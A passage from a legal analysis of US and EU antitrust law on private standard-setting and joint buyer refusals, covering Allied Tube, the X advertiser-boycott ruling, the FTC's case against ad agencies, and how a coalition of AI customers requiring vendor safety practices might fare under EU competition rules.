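Allied Tube was the largest American producer of steel conduit. It and others in the steel industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, at a cost of more than $100,000. Allied Tube's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees who did not work with electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that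 the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

The jury found that Allied Tube had acted at least partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found the company liable under the rule of reason, because packing the vote had harmed competition and was not the least restrictive way to oppose the product. It awarded $3.8 million, before trebling, for sales lost because of the market's reaction to the code, but nothing for losses caused by governments adopting the code into law. By 1987 the association had approved plastic conduit for all buildings.

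Allied Tube claimed the immunity that protects companies when they lobby for legislation, arguing that many governments copied the code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this claim by seven votes to two because companies with a financial interest had decided the content of a private standard, rather than trying to persuade an independent body. Companies were still free to lobby governments directly or to present accurate scientific evidence to the association. Justice White, in dissent, thought the steel companies had an even stronger case for immunity than the railroads in Noerr because they had made a genuine effort to influence the law.

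### What makes a standard defensible

In Allied Tube, the Court declined to set out general rules on when a private standard breaks antitrust law. But its decisions and later rulings by appeals courts suggest a working test. A standard is easier to defend if its criteria are objective, the group applies it through a fair procedure, the excluded supplier's rivals do not control it, and each user is free to ignore it. The test overlaps with the EU's soft safe harbour, but a standard that meets all four requirements is not presumed lawful.

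Suppose the warehouse operators who want collision sensors on forklifts publish a standard requiring a forklift travelling at a stated speed to stop before it hits a dummy. Any competent laboratory could check this, whereas a requirement for "adequate safety" would leave the testers free to favour a manufacturer they liked. Even a precise standard may need interpretation. The boiler code specified the water level at which a device had to cut off the fuel, but someone still had to decide whether a time delay was acceptable. The operators would need an impartial person to answer such questions.

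A fair procedure would let a manufacturer see the test in advance, submit evidence, learn why its forklift failed and appeal to people who did not make the original decision. The appeal needs to consider whether the decision was right, whereas the board that heard the appeal in Allied Tube asked only whether anyone had broken the rules. Under Northwest Wholesale Stationers, an exclusion is not illegal merely because there was no hearing. But a manufacturer that never received an explanation can more easily persuade a jury that the real reason was commercial.

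The most serious defect in a standard-setting process is control by a supplier's rivals, and customer groups are less prone to it. Warehouse operators do not make forklifts, so they have little to gain if a forklift manufacturer closes. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in DM Research v. College of American Pathologists (1999), in which a company that sold purified water to medical laboratories challenged a laboratory standard. The court rejected the claim partly because it saw no plausible reason for the pathologists to conspire against a supplier.

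Customers can lose this advantage if they rely heavily on one manufacturer for technical advice, since that manufacturer may recommend a test that only its own forklifts can pass. Yet a group that excludes all manufacturers may write a bad test. The operators could invite evidence from every manufacturer and leave the final vote to people who work for none of them.

In Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology (1989), the academy, a professional body for eye doctors, won because doctors were free to ignore its standard. It had called an operation to correct short-sightedness "experimental", and doctors who performed the operation said they had lost patients as a result. But the academy had not disciplined anyone for performing it, asked hospitals to forbid it or asked insurers to stop paying for it. The appeals court thought that doctors who disagreed with the academy should answer it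 publicly.

Another appeals court reached a similar result in Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute (1988), a case about a delay in certifying a new kind of rod for oil wells. The court held that an association does not break the law merely by failing to evaluate a product favorably, so long as it does not make others follow its advice. A safety group can therefore make an honest mistake without becoming liable.

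A group that corrupts a standards decision can be liable under antitrust law even if the standard is voluntary. The boiler code was only advisory, and the letter about Hydrolevel was not an official interpretation of it. In Allied Tube, the damages covered only what the manufacturer lost because the market reacted to the electrical code. When customers, insurers and inspectors trust a standards body, its opinion can ruin a product's sales even if no one is required to follow it.

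### From publishing a standard to enforcing it

In a footnote to Allied Tube, the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts look more strictly at joint efforts to enforce a private standard than at an agreement on what the standard should be. It cited Radiant Burners and Fashion Originators' Guild, which involved dress designers' boycott of shops that sold copies. The Court did not say that joint enforcement is always illegal per se. Under its more recent cases, per se treatment probably depends on whether the group is excluding a rival and how much power the group has.

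Suppose twenty operators publish the forklift standard and each decides separately what to buy. Fourteen choose only forklifts that pass, while six keep buying a cheaper model without a sensor because their warehouses have no pedestrians. The manufacturer of that model keeps some customers, and if they have no accidents, other operators may reconsider. If all twenty instead agree to enforce the standard by buying only forklifts that pass, the manufacturer also loses the six customers who had a good reason to disagree.

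The promise also makes the manufacturer's case easier to prove. Because the operators have openly agreed to refuse its product, the manufacturer does not have to persuade a court that their similar buying decisions resulted from a secret understanding. The operators cannot defend the promise simply by explaining how a standard informs buyers. They would have to show that the promise itself added some benefit, such as guaranteeing the customers a manufacturer might need before developing a sensor.

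A group can move towards enforcement without making such a promise. For example, the operators might ask insurers not to cover warehouses that use other forklifts. The insurers' refusal could matter more than the operators' own, as the gas distributors' refusal did in Radiant Burners. Publicity can also add to the harm. The appeals court in Allied Tube found that the steel company had "marketed" the stigma of its rival's exclusion from the code, though the Supreme Court did not decide how much that mattered. Publishing test results for every model is safer than campaigning against the ones that fail.

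### The 2004 Act and whom it protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Congress was concerned that plaintiffs could name these bodies as co-defendants even when they were unlikely to be liable, and that many of the bodies could not afford a long case.

The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards body's work on standards, which includes writing, revising and interpreting them and using them to test or certify products. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the FTC of its activities in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss from the body, not three times that amount. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers could still have lost to Hydrolevel under these rules, but it would not have faced triple damages if it had given notice in time.

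To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary consensus standards through an open procedure that balances the interests involved and provides due process and a right of appeal. Twelve customers who write a standard privately and then present it to their suppliers would probably not qualify. The Act also excludes agreements to fix prices or divide markets, and exchanges of price or cost information that standards work does not reasonably require.

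Even if an organisation qualifies, the Act does not protect the companies that take part in it, because its definition of a standards development organisation expressly leaves them out. Suppose a standards body and one of its members unlawfully exclude a supplier, which loses $2 million. The body would owe at most $2 million plus interest and legal costs, but the supplier could still claim $6 million from the member.

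The Act would therefore do little for the example coalition. The coalition could submit its three requirements to an established standards body, which the Act would protect while it developed and applied them. But if the twelve customers then agreed to refuse vendors that did not comply, the Act would not cover that agreement, because it would be the customers' own agreement about purchasing.

### Factory audits and university clothing

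Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Two of these letters concern working conditions in factories.

In June 2006 the Department reviewed a plan by the Fair Factories Clearinghouse, a non-profit, to run a database in which brands and retailers could share their factory audits. The Department had no intention of challenging the plan. Each member would decide for itself how to use the information, no member would have to avoid any factory, and members would not use the system to share prices. The Department also saw a benefit in letting members avoid paying for audits that another company had already carried out. The example coalition's first step, sharing information on vendors' safety practices, closely resembles this plan.

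The second letter, from December 2011, comes closer to approving a joint refusal. The Worker Rights Consortium monitors factories that make clothing with university logos, which universities usually license to clothing companies. The consortium proposed that participating universities require these companies to use factories it had approved. To be approved, a factory would have to pay a living wage and respect workers' right to organise. A factory without approval would lose this work from every participating university.

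The Department said it did not intend to challenge the programme. Each university would decide independently whether to join, and the clothing companies would still choose among approved factories and negotiate their own prices. University clothing was also a small part of the clothing market, so factories outside the programme would have plenty of other customers. The Department recognised that the programme could help universities protect their reputations by assuring customers that workers had been treated fairly.

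The coalition could use the second letter to argue that a shared purchasing requirement need not harm competition. But a university that licenses its logo already has some control over how companies use it, while an AI customer has no such control over a vendor's product. The reasoning about market size would also help a coalition with 12% of purchases much more than one with 35%. Neither letter prevents a supplier from suing, and the Department can change its position if the facts prove different or the plan harms competition.

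### The withdrawn collaboration guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the Justice Department and FTC's 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which explained how the agencies applied the rule of reason. Under the guidelines' safety zone, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market, unless the agreement was illegal per se or called for only a brief review. The coalition would have been inside the zone if it made 12% of AI purchases, even counting its banks' 18% share of retail banking, but not if it made 35%.

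On 11 December 2024, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines for collaboration among competitors, after the FTC's commissioners voted three to two in favour. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies objected that the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms, and might create safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes. They offered no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions.

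Under the next administration, the agencies asked the public on 23 February 2026 what new guidance should cover. The Justice Department (2026) invited comments until 24 April to help the agencies consider "reintroducing guidance built on the prior guidelines". Hogan Lovells' *The FTC and DOJ seek public comment on antitrust guidance* lists the topics, including information sharing and agreements that set conditions for dealing with competitors. New guidance on those subjects could help buyers that share a standard, although most of the companies they refuse to deal with would be suppliers, not competitors. The law firm Wiley noted in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026) that the agencies continued to bring cases in this area after withdrawing the guidelines.

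The agencies were still working on the update in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should address. The agencies do not appear to have issued them by late 2026. In November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether agreements among AI developers to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons should get special protection under antitrust law or be treated as ordinary safety cooperation.

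## Recent US cases against advertisers and other groups with shared standards

Two recent lawsuits show how American antitrust law may treat customers and their buying agents when they share a standard for suppliers. Both concern the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertising industry group. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the social network X's claim that advertisers had used GARM to organise a boycott. About three weeks later the FTC sued three advertising agencies over the same standards, and WPP settled the same day.

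### The brand safety floor

Companies that advertise online do not want their adverts to appear beside terrorist propaganda or on websites run by fraudsters, a concern the industry calls brand safety. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) traces the common standards to April 2018, when the six largest agency groups formed a joint body within their trade association. That September, the joint body published two documents. The Brand Safety Floor described content, such as online piracy, that no advertiser should support. The Brand Suitability Framework sorted other content by risk and let each advertiser decide how much risk to accept. An airline, for example, might avoid news of a plane crash that a clothing brand might accept.

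The World Federation of Advertisers set up GARM in June 2019. The six agency groups were founding members, and GARM adopted its own version of the floor and the framework in September 2020. In June 2022 it added misinformation to the floor, which made the standards much more controversial, because people disagree far more about what counts as misinformation than about what counts as piracy.

MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that the federation has always said the standards were voluntary and members could reject them. If they were, GARM resembled the eye doctors' academy in Schachar, whose opinion doctors were free to ignore.

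### X's claim and the missing rival

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on the network in the following two months and that dozens more cut their spending substantially. In August 2024 it sued the federation, and it eventually named ten companies as defendants too, including Mars, Nestlé, Lego, Shell and the social network Pinterest. X claimed the boycott had cost it billions of dollars. The federation closed GARM within days of the suit.

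The defendants replied that X had not identified who had agreed to what, or when. Some evidence in X's own exhibits supported them. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a strongly worded attack on the lawsuit, cites emails in which GARM's leader told advertisers that GARM did not make recommendations and that they should make their own decisions about Twitter.

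On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle held that X had not suffered antitrust injury, so it would have no claim even if the advertisers had organised a group boycott. She therefore did not need to decide whether they had agreed with one another.

The Supreme Court introduced this requirement in a 1977 case against Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment. Brunswick had taken over bowling alleys that could not pay their debts and kept them open. Rival alleys sued because they would have earned more if the failing ones had closed. The Court accepted that the rivals had lost money, but the loss came from increased competition, which antitrust law does not compensate. A private plaintiff must therefore show that its loss resulted from whatever made the defendants' conduct anticompetitive.

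Boyle followed the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which has read the requirement narrowly. In its view, a company that loses customers to a competitor has been harmed by competition itself. Boyle considered two possible ways to distinguish X's loss of advertisers from an ordinary loss of customers.

One was that the boycott served a rival of X. Boyle compared the case with Doctor's Hospital, an earlier Fifth Circuit case about a large hospital that allegedly wanted a competitor excluded from a health network so that it could charge higher prices. X had sued Pinterest, which competes with it, but had not alleged that Pinterest or any other social network was behind the boycott, or that the advertisers took their business to Pinterest as part of their agreement. In Boyle's words, the advertisers had pursued "their own collective interests as to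 where they place their advertisements".

Boyle treated any refusal by GARM as a refusal by X's customers themselves, because GARM consisted of advertisers and reflected their interests. It did not buy advertising space from X and resell it, so it did not stand between X and its customers in the way that the lumber retailers in Eastern States had stood between wholesalers and the public. MediaPost adds that, in her view, the advertisers had only decided not to buy for their own needs and had not tried to control whom else X sold to.

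That left X with the complaint that, in Boyle's words, "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X" (quoted by Simpson Thacher, 2026, the law firm that represented Tyson Foods). Boyle dismissed the claims against the federation and the American companies with prejudice, so X cannot amend them and try again. Because X's 165-paragraph complaint was detailed, she inferred that X would have mentioned a rival's involvement if there had been any. She dismissed the claims against the Danish energy company Ørsted and some other foreign companies only because her court had no jurisdiction over them, so X could in theory sue them elsewhere.

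### Whether customers can injure a supplier by choosing together

The ruling strongly favours buyers with a shared standard, because they rarely act for a rival of the supplier they refuse and usually buy for their own use. If other courts follow Boyle, most refused suppliers will lose before a court examines the buyers' market share or their reasons.

Her argument is weakest where it moves from customers who choose separately to customers who choose "collectively". Suppose a local newspaper sells advertising to ten shops for $1,000 a month each. Three shops dislike its new editor and leave. The newspaper loses $3,000 a month because it no longer offers what they want, and it has no antitrust claim. The other seven would rather stay, because the adverts bring in business, but they leave too because they promised the first three that they would. The newspaper loses another $7,000 a month,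 which it would have kept if the seven shops had decided independently.

Under Boyle's reasoning, the newspaper would have no claim for the $7,000 unless, for example, a rival newspaper had arranged the boycott. One possible objection is that the shops have stopped competing with one another as buyers, and that the $7,000 results directly from this.

The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, made a similar objection in a brief to the appeals court supporting neither side. *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* argues that Boyle merged two separate questions. To decide whether a plaintiff has suffered antitrust injury, a court should assume that the agreement was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss flows from the part of it that reduced competition. Whether the agreement actually reduced competition is a question about the merits of the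 case.

In the newspaper example, the $7,000 would satisfy the injury test. The newspaper could still lose on the merits if the town had several other newspapers and websites, because the shops' agreement might not affect the price or supply of advertising. The institute thinks X also passed the test, since X alleged that buyers with collective monopsony power had kept it from competing for their business. The institute takes no position on whether X plausibly alleged harm to competition.

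This distinction affects what a refused supplier has to prove and how long the case lasts. If a court dismisses the case for lack of antitrust injury, the buyers' share of the market hardly matters. If the court considers the merits, the supplier can try to show that the buyers were powerful enough to do harm, and it may obtain their internal documents if its complaint is plausible. Even if the buyers then win, they will have spent much more on lawyers.

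The economist and law professor John Yun (2026) supports X in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*. He argues that an association whose members jointly seek better terms from a trading partner harms that partner directly, whether or not one of the partner's competitors is involved. He cites *Professional Engineers*, the Washington lawyers' boycott and *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, none of which involved a rival of the customers who were harmed.

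These cases show that an agreement can be illegal even if none of the target's competitors joins it. They are less useful on antitrust injury, which nobody had to prove because the government brought all three. The private companies that won boycott cases in the Supreme Court, such as Klor's, Radiant Burners and Hydrolevel, had all accused a competitor of taking part, which fits Boyle's view.

Mandeville Island Farms (1948) is a better precedent for X. Three sugar refiners in California allegedly agreed on how much to pay for beets. The Supreme Court let a group of growers sue them for triple damages and held that the Sherman Act protects sellers as well as consumers. No rival grower was behind the agreement, so a supplier can suffer antitrust injury from its own customers' conduct, at least when they agree on the price. This makes it harder to accept Boyle's finding, reported in Bloomberg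 Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), that X suffered no antitrust injury even if it had been forced to cut its prices.

The advertisers could answer that they wanted to keep their adverts away from certain content, whereas the refiners wanted cheaper beets. A lower price for X's advertising space would then be a side effect of the boycott, not its purpose. It is less clear whether that difference should decide if X may sue, since X loses the same amount either way.

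Yun also argues, citing Hydrolevel, that an association's members may express an anticompetitive agreement through the authority they give its leaders. If so, X would not have to infer a conspiracy from many advertisers leaving at about the same time. The argument depends on how much authority GARM's leader had, and the emails in which he left decisions to individual members count against it.

### The appeal

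X appealed to the Fifth Circuit (No. 26-10394). It hired Paul Clement, a former solicitor general, according to MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X*. X then settled with the World Federation of Advertisers. The two said in a joint statement that the agreement resets their relationship, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*.

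The settlement did not cover the advertisers. Ars Technica's *X wants to keep suing advertisers* (2026) reports that X, in a brief filed on 5 August 2026, called their conduct an "unusually brazen group boycott" and argued that the boycott's direct victim should be able to recover its losses. Law360's *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit* quotes X as saying that Boyle "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers".

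The Justice Department took X's side about a week later, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have since defended the ruling. They argue that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. It could agree with the American Antitrust Institute about injury and still uphold the dismissal, because Boyle also found that X had not alleged harm to competition. Until the court rules, her opinion is the most detailed recent analysis of a buyers' boycott that did not involve the target's rivals, but no other judge has to follow it.

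### The FTC's theory about advertising agencies

Most large advertisers hire an agency to plan and buy their advertising, including choosing the websites where it appears, and agencies compete for this work. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, alleging that they had stopped competing over one part of this service. The FTC treats the agencies as sellers of a service to advertisers, whereas X had described a group of buyers that refused to deal with a seller.

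The FTC defines the market as media buying services in the United States. In 2023 the six largest agency groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that agencies billed for media, or 52%. The six were the three defendants plus Omnicom, Interpublic and Havas, which the FTC calls co-conspirators but did not sue in this case. Omnicom has since bought Interpublic, so five groups remain.

A hypothetical example shows how agencies could compete over brand safety. An advertiser wants 10 million views of its advert. One agency has software that checks individual articles, so it can use most news sites and pays $5 per thousand views, or $50,000. Another excludes whole sites, so it has fewer places to advertise and pays $6 per thousand views, or $60,000. If both methods protect the brand equally well, the first agency should win the contract, and the second will have a reason to improve its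 method. If the agencies agree to exclude the same sites, neither gains much by developing a better method.

The FTC alleges that in late 2017, before the agencies adopted common minimum standards, Omnicom was using a scorecard to weigh risk against cost for each client. Once the agencies had adopted the standards, the FTC says, each could be sure that its rivals were imposing the same trade-off on their clients, and all of them saved the cost of individual research and negotiation. In the FTC's account the main victims are the advertisers, who paid for a worse service, whereas X had accused advertisers of running the boycott.

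The FTC cites *Professional Engineers* to show that a social goal does not excuse collusion. It also relies on *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, where the Supreme Court treated a refusal to compete over a service much like a refusal to compete over its price.

### The evidence of an agreement

Much of the evidence is what the agencies themselves said. When they set up their joint body in 2018, a vice president of their trade association said that agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety. A WPP executive later described GARM as a place where agencies set aside their competitive relationships. In an October 2021 email to the six agency groups and others, GARM's leader wrote that the industry needed more than boycotts or pauses, and quoted the rule from the film Fight Club that nobody talks about the club.

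Such remarks are less damaging than the documents about what the agencies planned to do, because people who work on a legitimate standard also put competition aside for a while. In July 2019 a Publicis executive drafted a plan for the agencies to alert one another to content that they should "avoid and blacklist". In early 2022 Interpublic told its rivals that it was avoiding news sources that failed ratings by the company NewsGuard, and WPP and Publicis described their own plans. Competitors can define unsafe content without knowing how each of them will treat a particular supplier.

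The FTC also alleges that the definition was not neutral. In November 2021 GARM's leader suggested including "willfully misleading" content and gave the conservative website Breitbart as an example. GARM adopted the change. This raises the suspicion that the rule was a pretext, even if other websites also violated it.

The FTC alleges that conservative publishers' advertising sales fell dramatically but gives no figures, and it does not estimate how much more advertisers paid or how many customers they failed to reach. Its best example of agencies competing over safety is also awkward for its case, because it took place during the alleged conspiracy. In late 2019, more than a year after the agencies had adopted the common floor, Publicis planned a better guide to brand safety than the one WPP had published, and wanted to keep it for its own staff and clients. The FTC cites this as proof that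 agencies naturally compete over safety.

The agencies could also argue that the floor was only a minimum, since each remained free to offer stricter protection and the suitability framework left many decisions to advertisers. The European Commission accepts binding minimum standards for sustainability if members can exceed them. The FTC's theory is stricter, because under it the loss of the more permissive option is itself a harm. An advertiser that wanted cheap space on a site below the floor could not easily get it from any of the six agencies.

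A shared vocabulary can also benefit competition. The FTC acknowledges that the agencies previously had different views and terms for harmful content. If every agency defines hate speech differently, a website cannot easily tell advertisers how much of it they will encounter. But the agencies could have published common definitions and still let each client decide which categories to avoid.

The FTC asked only for an injunction, not damages or fines. The provision it used requires it to have reason to believe that a company is violating the law or about to do so. Because GARM had closed in August 2024, the FTC argued that the agencies could easily resume. The 2018 body still existed, and four days after GARM closed, WPP told business partners that it would keep following GARM's standards. The FTC also cited an October 2024 email in which a trade association executive wrote that the associations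 had agreed to wait and see "where the political chips fall" after the presidential election.

### What the WPP settlement requires

WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which refers to WPP's American media business by its legal name, lasts ten years and applies to advertising in the United States. Its main prohibition, which follows from the complaint, bars WPP from agreeing with other agencies to limit business with any publisher because of the publisher's news or its political or social commentary.

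The order also bars WPP from making an agreement with any third party that steers advertisers' spending, or leads WPP to turn advertisers away, because of what the order calls covered bases. These are political or ideological viewpoints (including judgements that a story is misinformation), adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party, and commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. They do not include fraudulent content.

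WPP also may not use its own lists of approved or excluded publishers if they rest on a covered basis. This restriction goes further than Section 1, which leaves a company free to choose its suppliers independently. To avoid the cost of litigation, a company may agree to more in a settlement than a court could order after a trial.

The order's exceptions protect each advertiser's own choice of publishers. A client can expressly tell WPP to avoid publishers for political reasons, and WPP can draw up a list for that purpose, but it may not offer the list to another client. WPP can discuss a client's spending with that client and with the contractors that carry out its campaigns. It can also still make ordinary business decisions on its own, within the limits of the order.

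WPP must file annual reports for five years, which include how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested for political reasons. A monitor paid by WPP will check the company's compliance, receive complaints from outsiders and report to the FTC every year. WPP must also cooperate with the FTC in any investigation or litigation on the same subject.

The FTC had already obtained similar promises from Omnicom in 2025, as a condition of letting it buy Interpublic. Omnicom agreed not to direct advertising away from publishers based on their political views unless a client asked it to. A company that needs approval for a merger has a strong incentive to accept such terms, even if it disagrees with the legal theory behind them.

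No judge has tested that theory in either settlement. The orders bind the companies that signed them, and other companies can use them to learn what the FTC objects to, but a court would not treat them as precedent.

### Why the two cases could end differently

| | X's lawsuit | The FTC's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Accused companies | An advertisers' association and ten companies | Three advertising agencies |
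| Alleged victim | X, which sells advertising space | Advertisers that hire the agencies |
| Competition said to be lost | Between advertisers as buyers | Between agencies as sellers of a service |
| Antitrust injury | Required | Not required of the FTC |
| Result | Dismissed in March 2026, appeal pending | Settlement with WPP, no ruling on the law |

The FTC enforces the law on behalf of the public, so it does not have to show that it has suffered a loss. It must prove that an agreement unreasonably restrained competition, but it would not have lost for the reason X did. The eight states' position is less certain because they sued partly under section 16 of the Clayton Act, and the Supreme Court has held that private companies using that section must show a threat of antitrust injury.

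A group of buyers can therefore win a lawsuit brought by a supplier it refused to buy from and still face government action over the same conduct. The government may also describe the market differently from the supplier. If the buyers compete with one another for customers, and their shared standard affects what they sell, an enforcer can ask whether those customers have lost a choice. That approach would work less well against companies that only use the product themselves and do not compete with one another.

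### The free speech objection

The FTC opens its complaint by discussing freedom of speech and describes a decade of online censorship, although its legal claims concern competition. Critics say the government's own conduct threatens free speech. Techdirt argues that GARM's advice to its members was protected speech, and that a congressional investigation and X's lawsuit destroyed the group without having to prove anything. Techdirt expects other industry groups to avoid the subject.

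Ars Technica's *Is it illegal to not buy ads on X* quotes a critic, Olson, who points out that courts have strongly protected ideological boycotts, even some that harmed competition. He thinks the FTC is unlikely to overcome those protections. According to Olson, the "least silly" version of the boycott theory is that advertisers combined to make X become a better place to advertise, which one could compare to making it offer better terms. Olson does not take that version seriously, but buyers who jointly demand safer products should, because they do much the same thing.

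The FTC can reply that it left every advertiser free to avoid any publisher for any reason, and objected only to agencies making that choice together. That is a reasonable response about the agreement between agencies, but it does not justify the ban on WPP's own lists, which would apply even if no other agency knew about them.

It is also unclear whether the agencies could rely on Claiborne Hardware and the other cases that protect political boycotts. Agencies sell brand safety to their clients, so their motives were at least partly commercial. A court might still hesitate to order a company to ignore political content when choosing where to advertise.

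### Coal, trucks and packaging

State and federal officials have also used antitrust law against environmental commitments. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest American managers of index funds. All three own shares in competing coal producers and had joined climate initiatives for investors. The states allege that the managers used their shares to press the producers to mine less coal, and that this raised the price of electricity. The managers deny this. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the claims go ahead.

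Texas v. BlackRock concerns shareholders rather than customers, but it shows what X's lawsuit lacked. The states allege a conventional harm, reduced supply and higher prices. The judge found their account plausible enough for the case to continue, but they still have to prove that the asset managers acted together and caused coal output to fall.

In July 2023, California's air quality regulator and the main manufacturers of heavy trucks made an agreement called the Clean Truck Partnership. The manufacturers promised to follow the state's emission rules even if someone successfully challenged the state's power to make them. The FTC investigated whether competitors had in effect agreed to limit which trucks they would sell. It closed the inquiry in August 2025, after manufacturers told it that they considered the agreement unenforceable and would not make similar ones. Like the advertising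 settlements, the inquiry produced no ruling.

An agreement can violate antitrust law even if a regulator is involved. American law exempts some anticompetitive conduct that a state has authorised, but courts interpret the exemption narrowly. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First Quarter Update* (2026) describes a Fifth Circuit decision that denied the exemption to a municipality because Texas had clearly authorised utilities, but not municipalities, to use their powers anticompetitively. Companies that promise to follow a rule even after it loses its legal force would have particular difficulty claiming the exemption, since the state would no longer require them to follow it.

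The packaging inquiries are the closest of these cases to a challenge to a buyers' standard. In late 2025 the attorneys general of several states, including Florida and Texas, wrote to the U.S. Plastics Pact, the Consumer Goods Forum and the Sustainable Packaging Coalition. These groups bring together large consumer brands and retailers, many of which buy packaging, and encourage them to use less plastic or more recycled material. The attorneys general suspected that shared targets might raise prices and reduce shoppers' choices.

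Such letters are not proof that anyone broke the law. A company that joins one of these groups and then decides alone which packaging to buy has much the same defence as the advertisers who said that GARM left decisions to them. Its defence would be weaker if it had promised the other members to drop a material by a certain date.

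## AI customers that jointly refuse vendors without safety practices

No court or competition authority appears to have ruled on a group of AI customers that refused to buy from vendors over safety. The example coalition would have to rely on decisions about plants, bananas, factory audits and advertising, and on guidelines that the European Commission wrote with other products in mind. Any conclusion about the legality of its four steps is therefore a prediction, which is more certain for sharing information and publishing a standard than for refusing to buy.

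### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The Commission's list of sustainability objectives doesn't include product safety, but *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) notes that the Commission defines these objectives broadly.

Some of the coalition's requirements would protect people who have no dealings with the vendor. For example, a risk framework might set out what the vendor will do if its model could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The Commission would probably accept preventing such catastrophes as a sustainability objective. This fits the definition fairly well, because a catastrophe would leave future generations less able to meet their needs, and the Commission's examples include resilient infrastructure. Other requirements mainly benefit the members themselves. A bank wants to hear promptly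 that its chatbot has been giving account holders wrong balances, as any buyer of a faulty component would, so the Commission probably would not accept chatbot accuracy as a sustainability objective.

If the Commission rejected both, the coalition could not use the soft safe harbour, but other provisions could still help it. The chapter on technical standards has similar conditions on openness and access. Paragraph 284, which keeps most refusals of suppliers from being restrictions by object, covers production processes of any kind. Article 101(3) can exempt any agreement that improves a product, whether or not the improvement relates to sustainability.

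### What the AI Act adds under the Dutch rule

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is an obvious candidate for the Dutch authority's exception for binding sustainability rules that nobody fully enforces. The Act binds companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Those duties are similar to the coalition's three requirements, but none of them is an exact match.

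| Coalition's requirement | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The provider need not publish its framework |
| Let an independent organisation test each new model | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | The provider may do the testing itself |
| Report incidents to customers | Report serious incidents to the authorities | The provider need not tell customers |

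The coalition wants more than the Act requires, but ACM protects only agreements whose sole aim is legal compliance. The Act's code of practice calls for more outside evaluation, but no company has to sign it.

The coalition could narrow its demand and refuse only vendors that break the EU AI Act. The duty to report serious incidents is probably precise enough for ACM, but the duty to evaluate models by state-of-the-art methods leaves more room for disagreement. It is also doubtful that these are sustainability rules, or that they can be called under-enforced yet, since the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026.

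Even under the narrower agreement, the coalition would have trouble detecting breaches. The garden centres could test a plant to learn whether a grower had used an illegal pesticide, but no such test would show that an AI vendor had kept an incident from the authorities. The coalition would usually learn of a breach because the Commission had found it, and by then the Commission would be enforcing the rule. If the members decided for themselves who had broken the law, they would be doing what the Slovak banks did to Akcenta. The Dutch exception for under-enforced rules is therefore very unlikely to help the coalition.

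ACM's other exception covers environmental damage, so it could apply to a demand for lower data centre emissions but not to a demand for safer models. Dutch law therefore leads to the same results as EU law on AI safety. The coalition's main advantage in the Netherlands is that ACM gives informal answers fairly quickly.

### The four steps under EU law

**Sharing information on vendors** is almost certainly lawful, whether the coalition makes 12% or 35% of purchases, if members record facts about vendors and don't share their own plans. The 35% coalition should take more care to let other AI customers use the records.

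**Publishing a shared standard** is nearly as safe. The smaller coalition is below the soft safe harbour's 20% limit, while the larger one's safety depends on how the standard affects prices and quality.

Suppose customers in the region spend €1 billion a year on AI model services, and outside testing costs a vendor €4 million a year. That is 1.3% of sales for a vendor that sells €300 million a year and 20% for one that sells €20 million. If the smaller vendor passed the cost on to customers, the Commission would surely call the price increase significant. But nobody has to buy a tested model at this stage, so the smaller vendor can keep selling without the test.

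The smaller coalition can probably lawfully promise to buy only from compliant vendors. If it negotiates openly with vendors, the Commission should treat the arrangement as joint purchasing, and the coalition's 12% share is below the 15% threshold. The banks' 18% share is above the threshold for selling markets, and they cannot safely rely on the 20% figure for sustainability standards instead.

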